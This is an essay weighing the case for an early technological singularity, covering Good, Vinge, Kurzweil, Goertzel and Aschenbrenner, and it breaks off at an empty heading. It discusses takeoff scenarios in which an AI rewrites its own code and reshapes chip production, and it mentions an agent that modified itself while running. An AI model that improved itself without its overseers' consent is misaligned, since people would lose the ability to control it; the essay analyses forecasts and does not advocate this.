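# Could the singularity arrive before mid-century? The case for early dates and fast takeoff, and how much weight it deserves

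## What is the singularity, and why is it usually dated to mid-century?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than humans make technological change too fast to foresee. The best-known predicted date is 2045, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil chose in a 2005 book and kept in its 2024 sequel. He expects human-level AI by 2029.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Kurzweil and people who expect the singularity sooner disagree mainly about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

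### Four ideas under one name

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he traced it to a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, an idea he could trace to an earlier source, the British statistician I. J. Good.

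In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

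The argument is not enough to date the singularity. Good does not estimate how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. He also starts from a machine already far more capable than people, so the argument does not cover the progress from human level to that point.

Vinge's own contribution was to argue that people can make some sense of a future in which minds like their own make the decisions, but that once greater minds make them, "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out a "what if" in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations far faster still would leave people about as far behind as people left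 the animals. He considered four routes to such minds: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Humans merge with machines, and afterward no distinction remains between the two. He thinks only people who had joined their brains to the machines would be able to follow what was happening. He is so much more willing than Vinge to describe what comes after the singularity because he expects some people to understand it.

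Finally, mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Plotted against time, such a quantity has a vertical asymptote, a date that the curve approaches ever more steeply but never reaches. Exponential growth has no such date, because something that doubles every year is still finite in every year. The curve has an asymptote only if the doublings speed up enough. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Kurzweil predicts extreme but finite growth rates rather than an asymptote, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he calls the word a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend the change.

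These ideas share a name but don't fully agree. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extrapolates present trends straight past the arrival of superhuman AI. That is hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing, or with Vinge's view that forecasts stop working at that point.

### An arrival date plus a gap

In the field's jargon a timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI arrives, and takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years. A date for the singularity is then a sum:

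singularity = arrival of human-level AI + gap

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity 16 years later, in 2045. Someone who accepts his 2029 date but expects a two-year gap would put the singularity in 2031, while a forty-year gap would put it in 2069. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2043 and a two-year gap would also name 2045, despite disagreeing with Kurzweil on both numbers. This is why surveys that put human-level AI near mid-century do not really support his forecast.

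Vinge, who would have been surprised if the singularity came after 2030, expected it very soon after human-level AI. He argued that if people can build a machine equal to themselves, there is little doubt that they can build a superior one shortly afterward. He pictured the post-human era as under way a month or two, or even a day or two, after the event that triggers it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included a short gap in their definition of the singularity, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Whether the gap is short is still an open question under Kurzweil's 16-year estimate, so it is better to consider the date of human-level AI and the length of the gap separately and ask for evidence on each.

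### The trend behind Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil gets his dates from the law he proposes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which holds that evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the methods of each stage to create the next, so progress accelerates. His main evidence is a graph of the computing speed that $1,000 in constant dollars bought, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. Five technologies sustained the trend in turn, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and Kurzweil expects another technology to take over whenever the current one levels off.

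The model underneath is simple. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that computers help to produce knowledge, dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is plain exponential growth. To get the acceleration that he saw in the data, he adds that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, as eⁿᵗ, and that knowledge accumulates with all the computation people buy, so that dW/dt = bNV. The solution is

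W = W₀ exp[(ab/n)(eⁿᵗ − 1)]

which is a double exponential: the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula that Kurzweil prints at this point is slightly wrong, with t² in the exponent, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.) That curve is

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve the doubling time is about 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045. In 2001, Kurzweil projected from it that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and that of the whole human race in 2049.

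An advantage of the method is that large errors in the inputs change the date very little. Because the curve is so steep, a hundredfold mistake about the brain's computing power moves the date by only about six years. It is less clear whether a similar law covers technology in general. A contributor to *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the speed record for crewed aircraft dated from 1976, and that the fastest passenger and military planes had both gone out of service. This is a fair objection to a general law, but it does much less to undermine the trend in computation per dollar, on which the dates mostly rest.

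### From computation per dollar to 2029 and 2045

The 2005 book derives its two dates from the trend. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015), by a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs the book's argument for 2045. The first four rows below come from Kurzweil's own account of 2029, and the rest come from the reconstruction.

| Step | Kurzweil's figure | What kind of step it is |
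|---|---|---|
| Computing power of one brain | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | Estimate; some others are 100 times lower |
| $1,000 buys one brain's worth | 2020 | Extrapolation |
| Effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Extrapolation of brain scanning, plus an assumption that understanding keeps up |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Assumption that this hardware and these models are enough |
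| Computing power of all living human brains | 10²⁶ per second | Estimate |
| $1,000 buys, early 2030s | 10¹⁷ per second | Extrapolation |
| World spending on computation | $10¹² a year by 2030 | Extrapolation, from over $10¹¹ in 2005 |
| New computing power each year, early 2030s | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ per second | Multiplication of the two rows above; the upper end needs cheaper hardware |
| $1,000 buys, mid-2040s | 10²⁶ per second | Extrapolation of a trend that speeds up |
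| New computing power that counts as a singularity | A billion times all human brains | Assumption |

The weak point in the case for 2029 was always the software. Kurzweil himself said that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. In 2005 he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and in the questions and answers on the book he noted that scanner resolution was doubling each year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. But as AI Impacts notes, he never compared the pace of this work with the pace of hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time. He was also wrong about how the software would be developed, though the hardware trend did help make it possible. The 2024 book credits the recent advances to neural networks with many layers, an idea from the 1960s that became practical in the 2010s once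 computing power and training data were cheap enough.

His threshold for 2029 is also demanding. In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most. He says a machine able to pass would have to hide how good it is, since instant answers to every mathematical problem would give it away, and that AI at this level goes far beyond the best humans in most fields.

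Kurzweil projects that in the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, each year's new hardware will have a billion times the computing power of humanity. Kurzweil chose to call that point the singularity, and he dates it to 2045.

Nearly all of the 16-year gap depends on Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold. By the same figures, each year's new hardware in the early 2030s already has between one and a thousand times the computing power of all human brains, so a threshold of one would have put the singularity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil says this is not yet a profound enough expansion of human intelligence. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would fail to transform the world if those of the mid-2040s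 would succeed. It suggests that his date makes more sense as an upper bound, a time by which something disruptive should have happened. It also has smaller complaints, for instance that Kurzweil counts the hardware made in a year when he needs the total in use, though this hardly matters because the curve is so steep.

The hardware trend, however, suggests a later date. To go from the early-2030s figures to those of the mid-2040s, computation per dollar has to double every five to eight months. The 2005 book put the doubling time at about a year, and Kurzweil now puts it at about 16 months. When he was writing the sequel, a dollar bought some 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, whereas yearly doubling would have multiplied it by well over 100,000. If $1,000 bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, as he forecast, yearly doubling would reach the mid-2040s figure of 10²⁶ in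 about 2053, and doubling every 16 months would reach it in about 2064.

None of this led Kurzweil to change either date. In his 2024 book, he says the singularity is on schedule and cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose consensus date for human-level AI had moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029, and at one point to 2026. He jokes that this technically put him in the "slow-timelines camp". But a forecast of human-level AI bears only on his 2029 date and doesn't support his estimate that the singularity will follow 16 years later.

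Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed what he expects to happen then. In 2005 he expected machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In a 2017 statement, reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he expected people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In 2024 he wrote of extending human minds "many millions-fold" through links between the brain and computers in the cloud. These measures may not be quite equivalent. According to the jacket of his 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s and vastly outstrip people by almost every measure. On that description, much of the gap between 2045 and the earlier dates others propose is the time needed to connect human brains to machines already far ahead of them. His view is therefore closer to theirs than the year alone suggests.

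Kurzweil's gap is also long because nothing in his equations changes when machines take over the design work. Like Good, he expects machines to redesign themselves in an ever faster cycle. But the acceleration in his model comes from growing spending, and he brings in machine designers to explain how the trend can continue once it is too fast for human designers. In his model, AI that improves AI therefore keeps progress on the same curve without making it steeper. Anyone who thinks it would make the curve steeper can accept his 2029 date and still have grounds for a date before 2045.

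From here on, "early" means clearly before 2045. A forecast of 2043 does not qualify, and a forecast in the 2030s does.

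## Why does Ben Goertzel expect it sooner?

Ben Goertzel accepts Kurzweil's date for human-level AI but expects the singularity to follow it sooner than Kurzweil does. He is an American AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, and he popularized the term "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997, as TechRadar points out, but Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only later. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, which is building a network to run AI on computers around the world without a central owner. He also leads work on Hyperon, a software framework that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning.

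Goertzel bases his early dates on two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. The first is that human-level AI could have come more than a decade before 2029 with enough money and effort. The second is that superintelligence will follow within about three years of human-level AI, whenever that arrives.

### Ten years, if people really tried

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009), covering a later talk, reported his caveat that it would take ten years if people really tried. By then he said he had seven years left, which kept the target at 2016. In a 2010 essay he again said ten years would be possible with ample, concerted funding, and accepted 2045 as a reasonable extrapolation of existing trends.

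In Liron Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast debate, Goertzel explained that Kurzweil's curves already include people's usual reluctance to put serious money into a technology before it has proved itself. He wasn't accusing Kurzweil of misreading the trends. He said that if people had really tried to make better chips in 1995, they could have done much better than they did.

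Goertzel favored AI over nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, as the route to the singularity. Nanotechnology needs new laboratory equipment, while a team can test a design for a mind on computers already on the market. He ended the 2009 talk by asking for money and C++ programmers.

Goertzel also preferred designing a mind to copying one. His *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) treats Kurzweil's route, reverse-engineering the brain, as one plausible scenario among several. He thought that programs not much like people, learning in virtual worlds, could reach human-level intelligence before anyone emulated a whole brain. One example, as Proulx (2007) summarizes it, is a talking parrot in the online world Second Life. Thousands of players would chat with such parrots, and the software would learn language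 from all of them. He was right that copying the brain wasn't the quickest route and that software could learn language from huge numbers of people, though it learned from their writing.

The 2007 paper also defends Kurzweil against the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that Kurzweil offers no proof that a singularity is coming, that scanning a brain would not explain intelligence, and that machines cannot go on improving themselves without limit. No forecast can meet the demand for proof. Kurzweil planned to build brain emulations first and study them afterward, so he didn't need to explain intelligence in advance. The objection about limits matters most for the gap, but a singularity requires only a ceiling far above human level, not unlimited improvement, and Goertzel argued to Shapira that the ceiling is very high. Evolution made the cheetah fast, but nobody thinks it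 is the fastest runner that physics allows. Physical estimates of how much information a given mass could store and process are many orders of magnitude above what a brain does.

The paper is much more cautious than the talks Goertzel had been giving about a singularity by 2016. It criticizes Kurzweil for overconfidence and for giving no confidence intervals, and concludes that AGI might be achievable within our lifetimes.

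### Can a forecast with that condition fail?

Human-level AI did not arrive by the end of 2016. When Shapira suggested that he had been a decade early, Goertzel replied that humanity certainly hadn't really tried. The reply is fair up to a point, because a forecast that depends on a real effort can't be tested until someone makes that effort. But unless Goertzel also said what would count as trying, he could use it to excuse almost any outcome.

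In the same debate he came close to doing that. He said "now our species is really trying", and pointed to trillion-dollar companies pursuing AGI and governments making policy for it. He credited the change to ChatGPT. If the ten years run from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, he has made a testable forecast of human-level AI by the end of 2032, which is also about the latest date he now gives.

If 2032 passes without human-level AI, though, Goertzel could still defend his forecast by saying that people had tried hard at the wrong thing. Later in the conversation he complained that the world was spending its resources on multiple replicas of ChatGPT and on military robots, and said nobody was trying to solve creativity, which he thinks current AI lacks.

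Some evidence on the condition comes from a survey Goertzel helped run. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the views of experts at a 2009 conference on AGI. Most expected human-level AI within the coming decades, and a majority favored combining several techniques, as he does. But they doubted that massive funding would have much effect, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Their skepticism is more interesting because they might have received some of the money. However, since 2022 companies have concentrated their spending on language models and got very rapid progress in return, which counts against the experts' view.

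A better reason to doubt the 2006 claim is that the price of computing power fell more than ten-thousandfold between Kurzweil's two books. If ten years of serious effort would have been enough starting from the computers of 2006, it is hard to see why a similar effort starting in 2022 should need until 2029. Goertzel himself told Shapira that researchers probably need machines at large scale even to run the experiments that would improve the basic learning algorithms. More money in 2006 would have bought more machines, but no plausible budget would have bought ten thousand times as many. So even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, that won't show it could have arrived in 2016.

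The funding argument also gives little reason to expect human-level AI before 2029. If Kurzweil's curves allow for investors spending more once a technology works, his forecast already includes the current surge in spending. Goertzel predicts an early singularity because he expects it to follow soon after human-level AI.

### A gap of two or three years

Goertzel expected a shorter gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI than Kurzweil did, because he thought Kurzweil had underestimated how much the exponent would rise once machines could do the research. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel put the gap at "significantly less than 16 years". He agreed with Bostrom, who expected it to last years rather than decades. Goertzel had already argued for an intelligence explosion in a 2011 paper with the AI researcher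 Richard Loosemore.

In the debate with Shapira he broke the gap into steps:

- **Software, 6 to 12 months.** A human-level AI rewrites its own code and uses the hardware it already has 10 to 100 times as efficiently. He cites how good language models already are at programming, mathematics and engineering, and how far from optimal ordinary human-written software is, with the Linux operating system as his example.
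- **Chips, another one to two years.** Meanwhile the AI adapts existing chip factories to make hardware better suited to AGI. He thinks the changes needn't be huge, and expects "another couple orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold.
- **New kinds of hardware, no date given.** Somewhere along the line the AI may invent a different sort of computer altogether.

He allows months for the software step, rather than the week he might otherwise have given it, because he expects the AI to be careful. He said he would go slowly too if he could upgrade his own brain with a soldering iron. His team has already added a small precaution of this kind to its agent OmegaClaw, which used to try out modifications on itself while running and now tries them on a clone first. He worries about an arms race between states, in which each AI would have to modify itself faster than its rival.

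Added to his dates for human-level AI, these steps give:

| Human-level AI arrives | Significantly superhuman | Far superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (his early date) | 2027–28 | 2028–30 |
| 2029 (his central date) | 2029–30 | 2030–32 |
| 2032 (his late date) | 2032–33 | 2033–35 |

If far superhuman AI brings the singularity, Goertzel's central estimate is the early 2030s, and even his late date is ten years before Kurzweil's. The table also shows that his conclusion depends little on human-level AI arriving in 2029. If far superhuman AI follows within three years, human-level AI could arrive as late as 2041 and the singularity would still come before 2045.

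The software and chip gains together come to between 1,000 and 10,000 times. At the rate Kurzweil now gives, computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months, which would multiply it about 4,000 times over his 16-year gap. Goertzel expects roughly that much improvement in a year and a half to three years.

This much improvement may not be enough. In 2024, Goertzel loosely defined superintelligence as having the cognitive and computing power of all human civilization combined, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. By Kurzweil's estimates, that is ten billion brains' worth. A single human-level AI that became 10,000 times more efficient would still fall short by a factor of a million. Running a million copies from the start would make up the difference if there were enough hardware, so Goertzel's conclusion may survive, but it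 depends on the copies as well as the two steps. Efficiency is also not quite the same as intelligence. A hundredfold gain lets the owner run a hundred copies, or one copy a hundred times as fast, and neither would necessarily have ideas that the original could not have had.

The figure of 10 to 100 times for software is his judgment, which he doesn't derive. Linux shows that general-purpose software contains waste, but it is weaker evidence of waste in the code that trains and runs AI models, because engineers already have strong commercial reasons to make that code efficient. The timing of the chip step looks more doubtful still, since even an extremely clever designer has to wait for factories.

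### His dates from 2006 to 2026

Goertzel has a reputation for early dates, but the exact claims differ, and journalists have sometimes merged them.

| Occasion | What he claimed | Date that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 talk | A positive singularity in ten years, if people really try | 2016, conditional |
| 2007 paper | Human-level AI might be achievable within our lifetimes | None |
| 2009 talk | Seven years left, on the same condition | 2016, conditional |
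| 2015 article | Human-level AI in one to two decades; the singularity significantly less than 16 years later | Human-level AI 2025–35 |
| March 2024 talk | Human-level AI in three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030; radically superhuman AI within a few years of that | Human-level AI 2027–32 |
| January 2026 article | Human-level AI in 2026 possible but not probable; best guess 2027–28 | Human-level AI 2027–28 |
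| 2026 debate | Human-level AI around 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032; far superhuman AI one and a half to three years later | Singularity about 2030–32 |

His unconditional forecasts have been fairly steady. The windows he gave in 2015 and 2024 both contain 2029, so he didn't push the date back as it approached. The exception is from January 2026, when he named 2027–28 in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026). Later that year he returned to 2029 without explaining the change, but a difference of a year or two is well within his uncertainty.

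Goertzel has set a demanding threshold for AGI. In Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he defined it as a machine with the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day. Live Science's report of his 2024 talk, however, used "singularity" to mean the arrival of human-level AI, which is why its headline mentioned 2027. Goertzel had given 2027 as the earliest date for human-level AI and expected radically superhuman AI within a few years after that.

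One of his January 2026 predictions has already come true. He expected AI to contribute to longstanding open problems in mathematics that year, possibly including progress on the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, describes a solution that OpenAI announced in September to the problem concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and the company's public model GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. In November, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of another Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports.

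### The evidence he gave in 2024

At the March 2024 talk, Goertzel offered three pieces of evidence that human-level AI was close: Kurzweil's extrapolations, the recent improvement of large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text), and his own work on Hyperon. The neurologist and science writer Steven Novella replied to all three that week in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024).

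Novella doesn't accept exponential growth as a general law of technology. Some technologies hit roadblocks or peak, so he thinks each one needs a detailed analysis. He sees the argument from language models' progress as more of the same, because it too infers a distant result from fast growth in one area. He finds Hyperon the most interesting of the three, since the brain also seems to work by connecting specialized parts. But nobody knows whether connecting many narrow systems would produce general intelligence or whether they would just run side by side. He guessed that human-level AI was 20 to 30 years away.

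But progress in language models is evidence about software, while Kurzweil's trend is about hardware, so using both shouldn't count as making the same argument twice. The evidence from language models has also become much stronger since Novella wrote. He gives no basis for his guess of 20 to 30 years, and he agrees with Goertzel more than his tone suggests, because he expects that human-level AI, when it comes, will probably come fast and take people by surprise. Combined with Goertzel's gap, his guess would put the singularity between about 2045 and 2057.

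Novella objects that better code isn't enough to make an AI superintelligent, because hardware and training data also set limits. Goertzel's sequence partly addresses the hardware limit, since its software step uses existing machines. Goertzel doesn't say where the extra data would come from.

Goertzel admitted in the talk that he could be wrong, and that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something". Novella calls this admission damning. That seems harsh, since in 2007 Goertzel had asked Kurzweil to admit uncertainty. But Goertzel's range of three to eight years doesn't allow for the possibility he admitted.

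### Why he thinks larger language models will not be enough

Goertzel places himself between researchers who call language models an off-ramp on the road to AGI and those who expect to get there by making them bigger. He told Shapira that a language model could be a valuable component of an AGI, a sort of knowledge oracle that the main system consults. On their own, he thinks, such models have four weaknesses:

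- They are bad at checking their reasoning against reality, which is part of why they state falsehoods with confidence.
- They have poor memory, both for past events and for what they are doing in the middle of a long task.
- They recombine what people fed into them, in a shallow way, and so lack creativity.
- They do not keep learning. A company trains a model and then freezes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because further training tends to overwrite earlier knowledge. Brains learn and act at the same time.

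He grants that companies are already working around some of this by attaching external memory to their models or pairing them with programs that run code or check proofs. As evidence, he cites the 600,000 lines of leaked code that surround the language model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He thinks these additions make good products but don't go far enough for AGI. He would replace backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, with predictive coding, which he hopes will let a system update its weights as it works.

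The evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether this is necessary. The AGI Society examined GPT-6 Astra against the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. So Goertzel is right that memory matters a great deal. But preserving its reasoning was enough for a nearly perfect score on this test, without the changing weights that he thinks AGI requires. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced is also hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only recombine things in a shallow way.

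Goertzel's view of language models is more favorable than it first appears. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said they could take over about 95% of human jobs, because few jobs need fundamental creativity. Someone who defines human-level AI by the work it can do might say he expects language models to come close to it.

This also makes it hard to tell when his gap should begin. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said after Astra's release in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society replied that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. If Huang is right, Goertzel's steps imply significantly superhuman AI between March and September 2027, so that prediction can soon be checked. If AGI has to match a really smart human on their best day, including in creativity, the gap may not have begun.

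Neither of his main conclusions depends on Hyperon. He told Shapira that both scaling up language models and integrating many methods would be consistent with Kurzweil's forecast. The gap argument assumes an AI that can do the work of good programmers and chip designers, whatever its design. Hyperon matters only to his further claim that his team can build such an AI before the large companies do.

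### Does his commercial interest matter?

Goertzel has a financial interest in people believing his forecast. SingularityNET launched a cryptocurrency token in 2017, which later merged with others into one called ASI (artificial superintelligence), with a market value of $541 million at the time of the debate. SingularityNET can pay developers from tokens it kept in reserve. Goertzel is also raising money for OpenBGI, a new venture that will build products on Hyperon.

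Goertzel's commercial interest matters most when weighing his claims about rival approaches. He sells an alternative to large language models, so he has an obvious reason to say that they will fall short, and his evidence for the alternative is thin. He says OmegaClaw surprised him by doing far more than he thought he had put into it, but also that this doesn't necessarily show up on benchmarks.

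Goertzel's financial interest explains less about his dates. He takes 2029 from Kurzweil, and in 2015 he agreed about the gap between human-level AI and the singularity with Bostrom, who was warning against the technology and had nothing to sell. Goertzel says he had already told Kurzweil that his gap was too long when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, twelve years before there was a token.

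## What do other advocates of an early date rely on?

Most other forecasts of an early singularity extrapolate trends in computer hardware alone or in hardware and algorithms together. More recently, the heads of leading AI companies have asserted on their own authority that the singularity is close or has already begun.

### Extrapolating hardware

Vinge based his dates on hardware, as Kurzweil did after him. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge assumed that hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, would eventually match the brain. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would need hardware well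 beyond that level.

The weakest estimate in this argument is of the brain's computing power. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. That gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that in that case there might never be a singularity. He predicted that hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work. It didn't, which is a point in his favor.

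Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same window but put more weight on the number of routes to superhuman intelligence. His list replaced biological improvement with networks of cheap sensors and processors spread through the environment. Having several routes favors an earlier date, because the first to succeed sets it. But all of these routes need better hardware, so a stall in hardware progress would have delayed them all.

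Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, as a teenager. In the opening, which Goertzel quotes, he calculated from the speed of existing computers, a doubling time of two years and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power that "the numbers match" in 2021, which seems to mean that computers would equal a brain by then. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive with the hardware and that a vertical asymptote would follow within four years, because each doubling would take half as long as the last once machines did the research.

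Human-level AI did not arrive in 2021, and Yudkowsky had disowned parts of the essay long before then. In December of that year, Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, attacked the practice of predicting when AI will arrive by comparing computers with biology. Software is the weak point of this method, as it is of Kurzweil's case for 2029.

### Extrapolating computation and algorithms together

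Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated from AI models rather than from the brain. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast human-level AI by 2027 and superintelligence soon afterward. He counts an AI system as human-level if it can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He expects such a system to be able to do nearly any remote job, though he allows that robotics might take longer.

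In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He starts with the computation companies use to train a model, then adds algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a given level of capability takes. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation counts the same as ten times as many chips. Computation and efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. He also describes "unhobbling", changes that let people get more out of a model, such as giving it tools or having it reason step by step, but he doesn't include these in the total.

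| Source of improvement | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to something like a remote coworker |

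Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argues that if another increase of the same size brings an equal jump in ability, the models of 2027 should outperform people with doctorates.

His best guess of five orders of magnitude is a little higher than his trends support. At half an order of magnitude a year, computation and algorithms would each contribute two over four years, for a total of four. To reach five, he needs the larger increase in computation, which he called only plausible and thought would require a computing cluster costing over $100 billion. A bigger problem is that his argument depends so heavily on the school comparison. The arithmetic doesn't show that an AI researcher's job lies five orders of magnitude above GPT-4, rather than four or eight.

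Aschenbrenner acknowledged another risk, that companies were running out of training text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one large archive of the web held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating text stops helping after a while. He guessed that companies would get around this by having models practice on problems and learn from their mistakes, but he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

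In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and could soon run them at ten or more times human speed. He thinks they could make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress, another five orders of magnitude, in a year or less. This would require research to go only ten times faster, with about a million times as much effort. He assumes such a small speed-up relative to the effort because the automated researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments, which he considers the most important bottleneck. In a slower scenario, the last parts of a researcher's job take another year or two to automate, the tenfold speed-up comes by 2028, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade.

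Most of his near-term forecasts look accurate in late 2026. He expected the largest cluster to grow from about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in 2024 to the equivalent of a million in 2026. The research group Epoch AI recorded a data center with 100,000 in September 2024 and one with about 760,000 in May 2026, and projected that three sites would have at least a million by November. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, which is almost exactly his rate of half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. He also expected investment in AI to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, and Epoch AI says capital spending is already approaching that figure.

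His record on capabilities is also good. When he wrote, the best models scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. By May 2026 a Google model had scored 94.3%, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that this took roughly 18 months, as predicted. Aschenbrenner also correctly predicted that models would become much more useful once they could think at length before answering. His main miss was revenue, which he expected to quadruple each year, while Epoch AI estimates that it grows about threefold.

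Companies no longer publish their algorithmic gains, so outsiders cannot properly check that half of his calculation. These results mostly confirm his premises about investment and hardware, and offer less evidence on whether five orders of magnitude will be enough. His forecast runs to the end of 2027. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

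Aschenbrenner had an interest in the outcome. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. OpenAI regarded a document he had shared with outside experts as a leak, while he says he was only asking for feedback on safety research. His motives matter little here because he lays out his reasoning. He says the essay rests on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. A skeptic can check everything except the gossip line by line, which isn't true of most of what the heads of AI companies have said.

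### What people inside the laboratories say

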